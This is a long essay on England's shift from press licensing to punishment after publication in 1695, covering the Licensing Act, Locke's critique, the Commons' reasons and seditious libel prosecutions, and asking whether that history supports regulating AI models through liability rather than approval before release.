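# From Press Licensing to Punishment after Publication: England after 1695 as a Model for Regulating AI

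## What are prior restraint and after-the-fact liability?

Prior restraint is a legal bar on publishing something, imposed before publication by a licensing rule or a court order. After-the-fact liability is punishment, or an order to pay damages, for an act already done or harm already caused. Policy writers often use the Latin terms *ex ante* and *ex post* for the same contrast.

England used both to control printing. For much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, it relied on press licensing, which required an official to read and approve a text before anyone could print it. Parliament let the last licensing law expire in 1695. After that, the government mainly prosecuted people for what they had published, especially for seditious libel, the crime of publishing material that tended to bring the government, its officers or its laws into contempt. Some people now want to regulate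 artificial intelligence in the same way, by letting developers release systems without prior approval and holding them liable in court for the harm that follows.

### A pamphlet under each system

In 1690, with licensing in force, a printer who wanted to publish a sixteen-page pamphlet accusing the Crown's ministers of pocketing money meant for the navy could not lawfully print it until a licenser had read and approved the manuscript. For a work on affairs of state, the licenser was a Secretary of State or someone he appointed. He had to predict, from the manuscript alone, whether the pamphlet would damage Church or state once printed. The author and printer had to satisfy him. If he refused, or set the manuscript aside and forgot it, the pamphlet stayed unprinted.

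A printer who went ahead anyway committed the offence of printing without a licence. Licensing therefore also led to court cases against those who evaded it, but these cases were very easy to prove because the prosecutor did not have to show that the accusations were false or that anyone had rioted over them.

By 1710 the printer no longer needs permission. The pamphlet is on sale within days, and ministers read it when everyone else does. They must then decide whether to prosecute, and find out who wrote, printed and sold a work that may carry no name. At trial the prosecutor has to prove to a jury that the defendant published the words and that they meant what the charge alleged. For most of the century judges, not juries, decided whether the words were criminal. If ministers do nothing, perhaps because they cannot find the author or because a trial would increase sales, the pamphlet stays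 on sale, whereas in 1690 official inaction kept the text from readers.

Under this arrangement, the prosecutor did not have to prove harm. A *tendency* to bring the government into contempt was enough, so the law punished the act of publishing and could do so before anything bad had happened. This matters for anyone who wants to borrow the arrangement, because most proposals for AI liability require actual damage.

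Punishment after publication can also deter people from publishing. A printer who has watched a neighbour go to prison for printing a pamphlet may refuse to print a similar one. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) makes the same point about tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Tort law compensates victims after they are harmed, but it also prevents harm because companies fear having to pay. The two forms of control therefore differ in when an authority decides about a particular case, but both can influence what people do before they publish.

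A court order blocking publication of a single text is also a prior restraint, but a much narrower one than licensing. Everyone else can still publish without permission, and whoever wants the text blocked has to persuade a judge.

### An AI model under each system

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. A developer makes one through training, a long computation that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

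"Publishing" a model can mean two different things. One is hosted access. Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that American frontier developers have traditionally kept their weights private. They run the model on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and get answers back. The developer can refuse a request, cut off a customer or take the whole model down.

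In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026 for others to download, modify and run. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, just as nobody could recall the pamphlet of 1710 once it had left the shop. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and can cut off users' access to the model.

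Under a rule of approval before release, a developer may not release an AI model until a public authority has cleared it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe a version that requires approval before training, before the release of weights, and before the developer opens API access. An agency would decide, much as the US Food and Drug Administration decides on new drugs, using the developer's own testing and analysis, including an account of how someone might misuse the model. The developer would have to show that the model is safe. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) quotes the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale on this reversal of the burden of proof. Under licensing, an activity is unlawful until the party that wants to carry it on "has proven otherwise." If the agency never answers, the developer may not release the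 model, just as a manuscript could not be published if the licenser never approved it.

The agency would know more than the licenser did, since it could demand experiments. Carpenter (2024) treats this as the defining feature of approval regulation, which joins a required minimum of experiment to a government licence that depends on the results. But he also doubts that the drug model carries over simply to frontier AI. It is hard to say what the regulated product is, and the possible harms are so poorly understood that nobody can attach probabilities to them. (How far governments already do this is disputed. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days and disclaimed any licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), while The Economist, in *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, reports that in practice developers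 now need permission.)

Under liability alone, the developer releases the model on its own judgement. Suppose that a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital sues, and a court decides the case, perhaps years later, with evidence that no agency could have had: what the model did, what the criminal asked it to do, what the developer's tests had shown and what the damage cost. The hospital has to prove that the model contributed to the loss. If the rule is negligence, it must also prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove this, because the developer would be liable however careful it had been.

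If the hospital does not sue, it bears the loss. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that developers are the first to pay for complying with rules set in advance, and they typically pass the cost on to customers. When the law instead waits until harm occurs, victims pay first and then face a slow and expensive process to recover the money. That process works badly for people without lawyers and for large groups whose members each lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

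### The argument from 1695

Put as a chain of premises, the case for treating AI as England came to treat print looks like this:

1. *England abolished press licensing in 1695.* For this to count in favour of liability, licensing must have ended because people judged it the worse system. That depends on why Parliament let the law expire.
2. *Punishment after publication then sufficed.* Testing this takes two inquiries, one into how the authorities punished printers and writers after 1695, the other into whether the harms that people feared from an unlicensed press came about. If they did not, the reason might be that the fears were exaggerated, or that prosecutions frightened writers into silence.
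3. *AI resembles print in the relevant ways.* Here it matters when courts will stop even a printed text in advance, and whether liability can deter harm that is vast and irreversible, meaning that no later payment, punishment or correction can undo it.
4. *Liability should therefore replace approval before release.* The conclusion needs a workable account of how liability would apply to AI models. It also assumes that there is nothing worth having between approval and liability alone.

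What England did cannot by itself show what a government ought to do, so the argument also needs a principle. The jurist William Blackstone supplied one in the 1760s, when he defined the liberty of the press as freedom from restraint before publication, with punishment afterwards for anything criminal. Whether he was right is a separate question from whether the arrangement worked.

Most of the present dispute is about the resemblance between AI and print, and much of it is about speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what a language model writes is expression, protected by the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, and that calling the model a product changes nothing because a book is a product too. But in the lawsuit Barthold starts from, over a boy who killed himself after talking to a chatbot, a federal court refused to dismiss the claim on free-speech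 grounds. Another essay in Lawfare goes further than Barthold and treats language models themselves as a form of "pure speech". Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies in effect that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Vagle thinks the question is open.

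Even if Barthold is right about speech, the premise is still unproven, because a model could count as expression in law and yet do harm in ways that a pamphlet cannot. A pamphlet about corrupt ministers can do harm only by persuading readers to act, while a model can write working code for someone who already intends to break into a computer system. Curl and Rozenshtein, who do not advocate particular policies, think that prevention is worth more where harms are hard to reverse or arrive too fast for a remedy, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also see a drawback to prevention for a technology with so many uses, because the regulator has to predict the harms and may forbid too much.

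Calling an approval requirement a prior restraint does not settle whether it is lawful or desirable either. Mark and Scher classify restrictions on releasing models as administrative prior restraints, but expect American courts to allow them. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi applies the term to White House plans for vetting models, but favours a formal regime for the largest models if it is hard to abuse.

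### Who has compared the press with AI

Few authors make the argument from 1695 in full. Writers on AI often mention the printing press, but usually to make the looser point that authorities panic over new technology. Barthold calls the anxiety about AI the latest in a long line of such panics. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* compares Elon Musk's remark that AI is "summoning the demon" with a sixteenth-century vicar's warning about the press. Hetzner (2023) reported that Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, uses the Ottoman Empire as his example, saying it lost its lead because it refused to adopt printing. Such comparisons may show that early fears are a poor guide, but they don't address what should replace a licensing system, a question that England after 1695 might help answer.

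Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law at McGill University, traces the English law of printing from the 1470s to the Statute of Anne, the copyright act of 1710, in *Understanding technology regulation through history* (*Journal of Intellectual Property Law and Practice*, 2025). He finds four patterns. The authorities supported the press at first and restricted it once it threatened their interests. The rules came from dealings between interest groups. When such groups formed an alliance, as the state did with the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, only disruptive outside events corrected the results. Economic power had the most influence on the rules.

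Cinar concludes from these patterns that influencing regulation required both money and a direct stake in the technology, and that regulation would end in monopoly and censorship unless a wide range of groups was involved. McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025) presents the second conclusion as a lesson for today.

That advice is about who should help make the rules, and one could follow it under either an approval agency or a liability regime. Cinar expressly offers no prescriptions because, he argues, AI's scale and speed have no direct historical parallel. He also does not examine how consistently officials enforced the old laws, which we would need to know to judge whether punishment was enough. But if he is right that the state and the Stationers kept licensing going for their own purposes, its collapse may reflect a shift in power more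 than the merits of licensing.

Newman (2025), in *The AI Attenuation Problem*, draws an analogy between the legal issues that generative AI raises and those that printing raised in England, and spends some thirty pages on the history of the English press. The journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis, in *Posts about artificial intelligence*, recalls that the authorities first held printers responsible, then booksellers and finally authors. He uses this history to question whether the makers of AI models should be liable at all, which is a problem for anyone who expects liability to replace prior approval. Kane, in *Printing press or coffee house*, describes the settlement of 1695 as ending censorship before printing while leaving both author and publisher liable for a treasonable, blasphemous or defamatory work. However, he is writing about social media, and he concedes that social media companies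 are not quite like publishing houses.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, comes closest to making the whole argument. He moves from the controls on early printing to AI and concludes that courts applying general law on harm, fraud and contract will usually do better than new rules written for a new technology. His history of the press stops before 1695, so he does not draw on England's experience without licensing. He does describe how licensing began. The Crown already punished people savagely after publication, but found that this came too late, because countless copies of a seditious pamphlet could be in circulation by the time its officers had identified it and caught the printer.

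## Why did England stop licensing books in 1695?

### How the Licensing Act worked

The law that expired in 1695 dated from 1662, two years after Charles II returned from exile to take the throne. Deazley (2008) explains in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* that most of it followed a 1637 decree by the Star Chamber, a royal court that Parliament had since abolished. Charles could already punish people for what they printed, because his ministers issued arrest warrants for seditious libel and the Treason Act of 1661 covered treasonable print. He also wanted to control texts before they appeared. While the bill was in committee, he had a Secretary of State tell the Commons that too free a press had helped cause the civil war.

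The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* divided books among licensers by subject. Each licenser could appoint someone else to do the reading.

| Kind of book | Who licensed it |
|---|---|
| Common law | The Lord Chancellor or Lord Keeper, or one of the heads of the common-law courts |
| English history and affairs of state | A Secretary of State |
| Heraldry | The Earl Marshal or, if there was none, the senior heralds |
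| Everything else, including religion, medicine and philosophy | The Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London |
| Books printed at Oxford or Cambridge, except on law or affairs of state | The university's chancellor or vice-chancellor |

Before printing anything, a printer had to enter the title in the register of the Stationers' Company and get a licence for the whole text, including the preface and dedication. The licenser could ask for two written copies of an English book. He kept one to check whether the printer changed the text after approval, and certified on the other that the book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or "good life or good manners". The printer had to print this licence at the beginning of the book, with the licenser's name and his own. He had to name the author only if the licenser asked.

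Other clauses kept the trade small enough to watch. They allowed only twenty master printers, apart from those of the king and the universities, and limited most of them to two presses. Each gave a £300 bond that he would print nothing unlicensed. A carpenter who built a press, or a smith who forged iron for one, had to tell the Stationers first or pay £5. Imported books had to enter through London, where customs officers held them until a member of the Company and a scholar chosen by the bishops came to inspect them.

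Royal messengers with a warrant from the king or a Secretary of State could search for illegal printing, as could the heads of the Stationers' Company, who had to bring a constable. They could enter any house or shop where they had probable reason to suspect printing, at any time, and demand to see the licence. If there was none, they seized the sheets and took the offenders to a magistrate, who had to jail them until trial. Searching the home of a peer, or of anyone outside the book trade, required a special warrant from the king or a Secretary of State. A printer was barred from the trade for three years after a first conviction and permanently after a second. Judges could add a fine, prison or corporal punishment "not extending to Life or Limb".

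Printers often ignored the licensing requirement. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 of the 491 items then known from 1668 and found a licence on only 52 (cited in Kazan 2023, *Liberating the Press*). The licensers were unpaid and often did not read a submission to the end. Kazan concludes that the government never meant to license every book, and used the lack of a licence to act against publications it disliked for other reasons. If so, England already relied heavily on punishment after publication before 1695.

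### A first lapse and a narrow renewal

The Act was due to last two years, but Parliament extended it through the Licensing of the Press Acts of 1664 and 1665, the second of which kept it in force until 1679. By then Parliament was fighting over whether to exclude the king's Catholic brother, James, from the succession. The Lord Chancellor asked for a press law that would "prevent offenses, rather than such as serve only to punish the offenders". But the Whigs, the party behind exclusion, depended on pamphlets to win support, and they let the Act run out.

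Charles II subdued the press without the Licensing Act. In 1680 he issued a proclamation suppressing every newsbook that lacked official permission. He prosecuted opponents, and Roger L'Estrange, the official who had policed printing under the Act, attacked them in his own newspaper. By August 1684 only four periodicals were still appearing, according to Kazan. The end of licensing had not by itself produced a free press. James II still thought the Act worth having, and a loyal Parliament revived it in 1685.

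James II's use of licensing did the system lasting harm. In 1686 the Stationers seized copies of *Episcopalia*, a book of letters on the differences between the Church of England and Rome, so a law meant to protect the Church was now being used to suppress its defenders. After the Revolution of 1688 replaced James with William III and Mary II, licensers offended both parties. James Fraser lost the job after he licensed a book that outraged the Tories, the party of Crown and Church. His Tory successor, Edmund Bohun, licensed Charles Blount's pamphlet arguing that William and Mary ruled by right of conquest. Both Houses of Parliament condemned the pamphlet in January 1693 and had Bohun dismissed. Because he had licensed it, nobody could blame its publication on evasion of the law this time.

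The Act came up for renewal a few weeks later. Its supporters put it into a bill that continued many expiring laws, which made it harder to oppose, and the Commons carried the bill by only 99 votes to 80. In the Lords, some members wanted to exempt any book that bore the names of its author and printer. They lost, and eleven peers protested that the Act subjected learning to "a mercenary, and perhaps ignorant, Licenser". Kazan suspects that they objected more to the searches of peers' houses. Parliament renewed the Act for only one year, and then until the end of the next session.

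### Locke's memorandum

The philosopher John Locke wrote a critique of the Act, probably in December 1694, for friends in Parliament. One of these friends was Edward Clarke, the member for Taunton. Locke, Clarke and the lawyer John Freke formed a group called the "College", which promoted legislation through Clarke.

Robertson (2020), in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, quotes the memorandum at length. Locke began with the ban on heretical, seditious, schismatical or offensive books. He thought these words were so broad that a book could be licensed only if it suited whoever governed Church or state at the time. He wrote that belief in the Earth's motion might be judged heresy, as belief in the antipodes (inhabited lands on the far side of the globe) once had been.

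Locke argued that a man should have "liberty to print w'ever he would speak" and should answer for breaking the law in print just as he would in speech. He said the Licensing Act gagged people for fear of what they might say. The same reasoning, he argued, would also require tying people's hands in case they turned violent and imprisoning everyone suspected of being capable of treason.

Locke's argument was about when the law should act. He left the crimes of heresy and sedition in place but objected to treating every writer as a suspect before he had done anything. Listeners can usually see who is speaking, but a pamphlet may carry no name, so Locke proposed to forbid the sale of any book without its printer's or bookseller's name. That person would answer for anything unlawful in it "as if he were the author", unless he could produce whoever had given him the text. *Commentary on Locke's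 Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (Deazley, 2008) quotes Locke's view that this was "all the restraint ought to be upon printing". Applying his argument to AI also requires that somebody identifiable answer for what is released.

Blount had already compared printing with speech in 1679, and an anonymous petition of 1693 argued that people talked, preached and wrote at their peril without a licenser, and could print on the same terms. Bohun objected that by the time a court punished people for writing seditious papers, the papers would "have done a great part of the Mischief intended by them". A pamphleteer of 1699 likewise argued that licensing stopped a contagion at its source, whereas penal laws took effect when the infection might already have spread. Locke's comparison does not answer this objection, because a pamphlet, unlike a spoken sentence, can reach people outside the room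 and keep circulating while its author is in prison.

Kazan estimates that more than half of Locke's memorandum was about the price of books. The Stationers held exclusive rights to the classical authors, and Locke complained that they sold bad editions at high prices while scholars in Holland bought better ones for less. He thought it absurd that anyone should own the works of writers who had died before printing reached Europe, and suggested limiting rights bought from living authors to 50 or 70 years. Some call this a side issue, but Robertson replies that the freedom to read matters as much as the freedom to print. That is fair, but Parliament could have ended the Stationers' monopoly without ending licensing.

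### What Parliament did in 1695

On 30 November 1694 the Commons appointed a committee to decide which expiring laws to keep. In January it recommended renewing the Licensing Act. On 11 February the House rejected that advice without a formal vote and appointed another committee, which included Clarke, to draft a replacement for the Act.

Clarke presented the new bill in March. Historians disagree about what was in it. Deazley, citing its clauses, finds that it kept licensing for books on religion, law, history and affairs of state, while Kazan holds that it contained no compulsory licensing. Clarke and Freke told Locke that it gave "an absolute Liberty for the printing every thing that is Lawful to Speak", which fits Kazan's reading better. The bill also required printers to give notice of any new press and to put their name and place of work on everything they printed, so that the courts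 could find them. Locke's own position on licensing is clearer. Kemp (2019), in *Locke the Censor, Locke the Anti-Censor*, credits the historian Mark Goldie with correcting the belief that Locke would have accepted a milder form of it.

The court, the bishops and the Stationers all objected that the bill did not protect property in books. Freke and Clarke thought each meant something different by this. The court wanted to keep granting patents, and the Stationers wanted control through their register. The bishops joined in because property was "a very popular word, which Licensor is not". The bill was still in committee when the session ended.

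Meanwhile the Commons had sent the Lords the general bill to continue expiring laws, without the Licensing Act in it. The House of Lords Journal shows the peers working on this bill in committee on 3 April. They put the Licensing Act back in and returned the bill to the Commons. The Commons refused the change and had Clarke's committee write down the reasons. Clarke read out eighteen on 17 April, and the Commons agreed to them. The Lords gave way the next day. The Act expired when the session closed on 3 May 1695.

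The House of Commons Journal prints the reasons in full. According to the first, the Act "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made", because it set no penalty for seditious and treasonable books, whose authors the common law could punish anyway, and imposed heavy penalties for matters that concerned neither Church nor state. This criticism was a little unfair, since the penalty clause did cover printers who broke any part of the Act, including the ban on seditious books, though it did not cover authors outside the trade.

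Several other reasons concern official power:

- The Act did not fix the licenser's fee, which had allowed "great Oppression".
- It banned "offensive" books without defining them. Had James II stayed on the throne, the Commons said, books against popery would have counted as offensive. (The Journal actually prints "would not", an obvious slip.)
- It opened every house, a peer's included, to search by day or night on a messenger's suspicion.
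- It let judges impose any punishment short of death or mutilation.

Twelve of the eighteen reasons are mainly about trade and property. The Stationers could block "innocent and useful Books" by refusing to register them, or could claim other people's work as their own. The Act set no deadline for the inspectors to come to the customs house, so an importer might be ruined while his stock rotted. A customs officer could not lawfully open a packet of books until the inspectors came, but he could not know that it held books until he opened it. The last reason is that one clause exempted a single man, the printer John Streater, from the entire Act.

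A better-drafted licensing law could have corrected many of these faults by setting a fixed fee, a deadline for decisions and limits on punishment, and a modern approval agency could have all three. The objection to the word "offensive" is harder to resolve through drafting, because the licenser's judgement would still depend on who appointed him.

### The bills that failed

In May 1695, nobody could be sure that licensing was gone for good. When Parliament met again in November, the Commons allowed Clarke and Robert Harley to bring in another printing bill. It would have let printers work in York, Bristol and Norwich if they registered with the mayor or bishop. A printer could also skip the licence if he sent the licenser each sheet of a new book as it came off the press, which would have been closer to notifying the licenser than seeking his approval. The Stationers, the Church and the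 Crown all found fault with the bill, and it failed.

Kazan counts nine press bills between May 1695 and 1710, none of which passed the Commons. Only one set out to revive the Licensing Act, and a committee was still preparing it when the session ended in 1696. Deazley counts twelve attempts over ten years, starting with Clarke's first bill and including a law against blasphemy, the only one that succeeded. Most of the clergy wanted licensing back, but Robertson notes that even Thomas Tenison, the Archbishop of Canterbury, left it out of the press bills he proposed. These failed too, and Tenison complained in 1704 that they had been defeated simply "because they were bills of restraint".

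A bill of 1699 met a more principled objection. William Cowper, a member present at the debate, reported the Commons' view that making any one person the judge of what was fit to publish was "contrary to the Liberty of a free people". Others proposed ways to keep track of print without judging it. In 1700 Lewis Maidwell suggested a "register of the press" who would record every book's title and its printer or bookseller before publication, but would not read the book. The writer Daniel Defoe also wanted new rules for the press, and proposed compulsory names on publications. He remarked in 1709 that a licenser "will not go down with a Nation of Liberty".

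### Accident or choice?

The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay thought that the Commons of 1695 "knew not what they were doing". He praised the end of licensing as a greater service to liberty than Magna Carta, but said that the Commons objected only to details and never asked whether unlicensed printing was a blessing or a curse. Many historians have followed him, and some still call the end of licensing an accident. Deazley similarly finds that the Commons' reasons were mostly practical and commercial, with little about free speech.

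The scholar Alan Downie is among those who accept Macaulay's account. According to Robertson, Downie attributes the failure to restore licensing mainly to the government's growing skill with news and propaganda, which made prior control unnecessary. Charles II's recovery after 1679 shows that this was possible. However, Downie's argument explains what happened after 1695, but not why the Commons refused the Act.

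Inefficiency is a more direct answer, and the Commons listed it first among their eighteen reasons. The licences missing in 1668 support this, as does L'Estrange's complaint in 1663 that not one bookseller had paid a fine. But the system had worked badly for thirty years, and Parliament had kept renewing it. Kazan makes the same point about nearly all the objections, many of which go back to *Areopagitica*, Milton's 1644 attack on licensing. Kazan attributes the end of licensing to changes in the economy. After 1688 the courts and Parliament turned against monopolies granted by the Crown, and from 1694 the new Bank of England needed an informed public that would lend to the state. The monopoly argument fits the Commons' second reason, which questions the Crown's right to grant printing patents. The argument about public credit is weaker, because the Commons did not mention it in any of their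 reasons, and Kazan's own examples of financial news from 1694 appeared while the Act was in force.

Robertson argues that ending licensing was a considered choice. He finds Locke's arguments in the Commons' reasons, especially the passage on "offensive" books, and points to writers who had defended a free press in print since 1689, including Blount. A member of Parliament told Bohun in January 1694 that one side of the House was "against any restraint of the press". Robertson admits that the reasons contain no rousing attack on censorship, but Macaulay's "not a word" still goes too far, because an objection to letting officials decide what counts as offensive is an objection to licensing itself. The parties also had a selfish motive for sharing that objection. A law of December 1694 required a general election at least every three years, so each party could expect its writings to be subject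 at times to the other's licensers.

The sequence of events supports Robertson on licensing and Macaulay on what followed. The Commons rejected the Act in February, rejected it again when the Lords sent it back in April, and never restored licensing, so the end of licensing is hard to call an accident. But on the day the Commons first rejected the Act, they also asked for a replacement. Clarke's bill would have registered presses and made printers identify themselves, but it failed largely because of a dispute over who owned the right to copy books. England therefore ended licensing without requiring every book to name someone answerable for it, which Locke thought was necessary for punishment after publication.

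## How were printers and writers punished after 1695?

After the Licensing Act lapsed, ministers could no longer charge a printer simply for printing without a licence. They sometimes prosecuted printed attacks on the government as treason, but usually as seditious libel. Judges had developed this crime case by case, without a statute defining it, and after 1695 they made it easier to prove.

### What counted as a seditious libel

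John Tutchin's paper, the *Observator*, complained of corruption in the running of the navy. The Attorney General charged him over six issues of the paper. Tutchin stood trial at the Guildhall in London on 4 November 1704, according to a one-page account printed that year, *The tryal and examination of Mr. John Tutchin*. His lawyers argued that a text could be a libel only if it attacked a particular person.

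Sir John Holt, the Lord Chief Justice, told the jury that this was "a very strange doctrine", according to *Records of Judicial Cases (1691-1710)*. Holt reasoned that anyone who says that corrupt men hold office is criticising the government that appointed them. He said that a government needs the people's good opinion, and that "no government can subsist" if nobody has to answer for spoiling that opinion. He asked the jury whether Tutchin's words tended "to beget an ill opinion of the administration of the government", a test that made almost any serious criticism a crime.

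Defendants could not clear themselves by proving that their criticism was true. The rule went back to the Star Chamber, which held in the early 1600s that a true libel could disturb the peace as much as a false one. Rushton's *The Rise and Fall of Seditious Words, 1650 to 1750* notes that the judge Edward Coke took the same view. Judges were still applying the rule in 1820, when Sir Francis Burdett, a member of Parliament, stood trial for denouncing the killing of protesters by cavalry at Manchester the year before. Burdett's lawyers offered evidence that his account was accurate, but the judge refused to hear it. He explained, in the judgment printed in *Records of Judicial Cases (1763-1820)*, that a publication was libelous because of "the temper with which it is published". If truth were the test, he said, an honest writer who made a mistake would be guilty. He added that a person accused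 of a crime should be able to answer in court, not in the newspapers. That argument has some force when the accused is a private person, but ministers controlled the prosecutions, so a writer with evidence against a minister could hardly expect them to bring the case.

Prosecutors also had to allege a malicious and seditious intent, but judges inferred it from the text, so a writer gained little by proving that he had meant well. Booksellers faced something close to strict liability, because the law presumed that a master had authorised what his servants sold. In 1770 a jury convicted John Almon on this basis after someone in his shop had sold a libel.

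Judges also kept juries from deciding whether the words were libellous. The prosecutor had to set out the offending words in the charge. Where the writer had used initials or a fable, the prosecutor added "innuendoes", short explanations of whom or what the words referred to. By the 1730s judges were telling juries to decide only whether the defendant had published the words and whether the innuendoes were right. They treated libel itself as a question of law, which they could settle by reading the charge. Holt had been less strict and had asked Tutchin's jury to consider the tendency of the words. The jury convicted Tutchin, but he escaped punishment because of a mistake in the dates on the writs that summoned the jurors.

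### A substitute for licensing?

The legal historian Philip Hamburger argued in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1985 that judges reshaped seditious libel to replace licensing. He was disputing the older view that the common-law courts took over a fully formed crime from the Star Chamber and used it throughout the seventeenth century. In his account, officials had dealt with hostile print mainly through licensing and treason law, and libel law was at first too narrow to replace them. In 1696, a year after licensing ended, the Treason Trials Act gave treason defendants the right to a lawyer and a copy of the charge, which made convictions harder to get. Holt and his colleagues then widened libel law, most importantly by ruling in Tutchin's case that a text could libel the government without naming anyone.

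In *The Revolution in Freedoms of Press and Speech* (2020), the lawyer and historian Wendell Bird supports this dating. He finds that the courts mostly developed the rules for these prosecutions between 1696 and 1706, and that Lord Mansfield, Chief Justice from 1756, refined them. Mansfield presented the rules as ancient, but Bird thinks they were not. However, Bird's chapter *The Crimes of Seditious Libel and Seditious Speech* gives more weight to the Star Chamber, which he says created the crime and supplied precedents that judges adopted after the Revolution of 1688.

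The Crown was already prosecuting people for seditious libel before 1695. Henry Care faced the charge around 1680 for attacking the government in his weekly paper, and James II brought it against seven bishops in 1688. These cases do not contradict Hamburger's claim that judges broadened the crime after 1695 and made it easier for the Crown to prove. His explanation of why they did so is less well supported. The timing suggests that they were replacing licensing, but Holt justified his ruling by what every government needs and did not mention the Licensing Act.

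Hamburger's thesis also fits Kazan's view that officials had used licensing as an easy way to convict. They lost it in 1695, but the new rules restored much of that ease. So after licensing ended, judges strengthened the existing criminal law rather than finding it sufficient as it was.

### The pillory and the gallows

Daniel Defoe published *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters* anonymously in December 1702. The pamphlet imitated an angry Anglican who wanted to banish or hang Protestants outside the Church of England, and some readers took it seriously. The government offered £50 for information and printed a description of Defoe. Its officers caught him in May 1703, and he pleaded guilty. The court fined him 200 marks, about £133, and ordered him to stand in the pillory three times and find people to guarantee his good behaviour for seven years.

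The pillory was a wooden frame that held a prisoner by the head and hands in a public place. How much he suffered depended on the crowd, which might throw stones and sometimes killed the prisoner. Defoe's crowd drank his health and bought copies of the poem he had written for the occasion. Prison hurt him more, because his brick and tile business collapsed while he was in Newgate. That November, Robert Harley, who had sponsored a printing bill with Edward Clarke in 1695, arranged Defoe's release, and Defoe went to work for the government as a writer and informant.

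After licensing ended, printers and writers could still be executed for expressing the opinion Parliament feared most, that the exiled Stuart claimant had a right to the throne. A statute of 1707 made it treason to maintain this in writing or print. John Matthews, a printer of about eighteen, produced a pamphlet making that argument, *Vox Populi, Vox Dei*. An Old Bailey jury convicted him in 1719, and he was hanged at Tyburn that November. He was the last English printer to be executed for something he had printed.

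### One prosecution from arrest to sentence

Richard Francklin published the *Craftsman*, the leading paper opposed to Sir Robert Walpole's ministry. A jury acquitted him in 1729. In January 1731 he printed a letter, supposedly from The Hague, suggesting that ministers were about to abandon the allies they had gained by the Treaty of Seville, and the Crown prosecuted him again.

A case like this usually began with a warrant from a Secretary of State. Royal messengers arrested the suspect, searched his premises and seized his papers. He then stayed in custody unless he gave bail, a pledge of money that he would appear in court.

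The Attorney General then charged Francklin by filing an *ex officio* information, a written accusation made on the Attorney General's own authority. In most serious criminal cases, the prosecutor first had to bring witnesses before a grand jury, and the case went ahead only if at least twelve of its members found the charge credible. An information avoided this step. Lord Folkestone, an opposition member of Parliament, attacked the procedure in a speech recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 28 March 1811 vol 19 cc548-612*. He pointed out that the Attorney General needed no statement on oath, could charge a man over something published twenty years earlier, and could then put off the trial. Even for treason, the Crown had only three years to prosecute.

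Francklin's case came before Lord Chief Justice Raymond and a special jury in December 1731. An officer of the court drew up the list from which the two sides chose a special jury. Folkestone later said in a speech that most special jurors by then had connections with government offices, and that men applied to be on the list because the work paid. He was making a case against the Attorney General, so "most" may be an exaggeration, but he could cite a former sheriff of London who had received such applications.

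Francklin's lawyers wanted to prove that the letter was genuine. Raymond refused to let them because truth made no difference, and he told the jury that the court would decide whether the letter was a libel. The jury convicted Francklin. The court fined him £100, imprisoned him for a year and required sureties totalling £2,000 for seven years' good behaviour. Goff's *Early English Newspapers and the Law* uses him as the example of a publisher who suffered the full range of penalties.

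The sureties probably mattered more than the fine. Francklin and the friends who stood surety for him would forfeit the money if he offended again within seven years, and a prisoner who could not find sureties stayed in prison. The sentence therefore punished Francklin for the letter and also limited what he would publish next. Nobody read his paper before publication, but his friends now had a financial reason to stop him from offending again.

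### Wilkes, Entick and the search for authors

Parliament had not made printers put their names on their work, so the government often had to find out who was responsible. It did so with general warrants, which named no one and ordered messengers to arrest whoever had written, printed or published a text. On 23 April 1763, number 45 of the *North Briton* attacked the speech in which George III had praised the peace with France. The National Archives' *The scandalous case of the North Briton number 45* explains that Lord Halifax, a Secretary of State, issued a warrant that named none of the people behind the issue. The messengers arrested nearly fifty people, including John Wilkes, the member of Parliament who had written the attack.

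The Court of Common Pleas released Wilkes within a week because he was a member of Parliament. Members were immune from arrest except for treason, felony and breach of the peace, and the court held that a libel was not a breach of the peace. It rejected his other arguments, that the warrant cited no evidence and did not quote the offending words. Both Houses then resolved that the immunity did not cover seditious libel. Wilkes fled to France, and a court convicted him in his absence. After his return in 1768, he received 22 months in prison and fines of £1,000.

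The printers, and later Wilkes, sued the men who had arrested them. Juries awarded large damages, including £300 to a journeyman printer whom the messengers had held for about six hours and treated well. Wilkes won £1,000 from an under-secretary in 1763 and £4,000 from Halifax in 1769. The Court of King's Bench condemned general warrants in 1765.

*Entick v. Carrington*, decided the same year, dealt with the search for papers. John Entick wrote for an opposition weekly, and royal messengers broke into his house and took his books and papers. The heading of the full report, *Entick v. Carrington*, gives the main point as the seizure of papers in a seditious libel case, while the editor's note in *Records of Judicial Cases (1763-1820)* treats the decision as the end of general warrants. Lord Camden, the Chief Justice, found no authority in any law book for such a search, and Entick kept the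 £300 a jury had awarded him.

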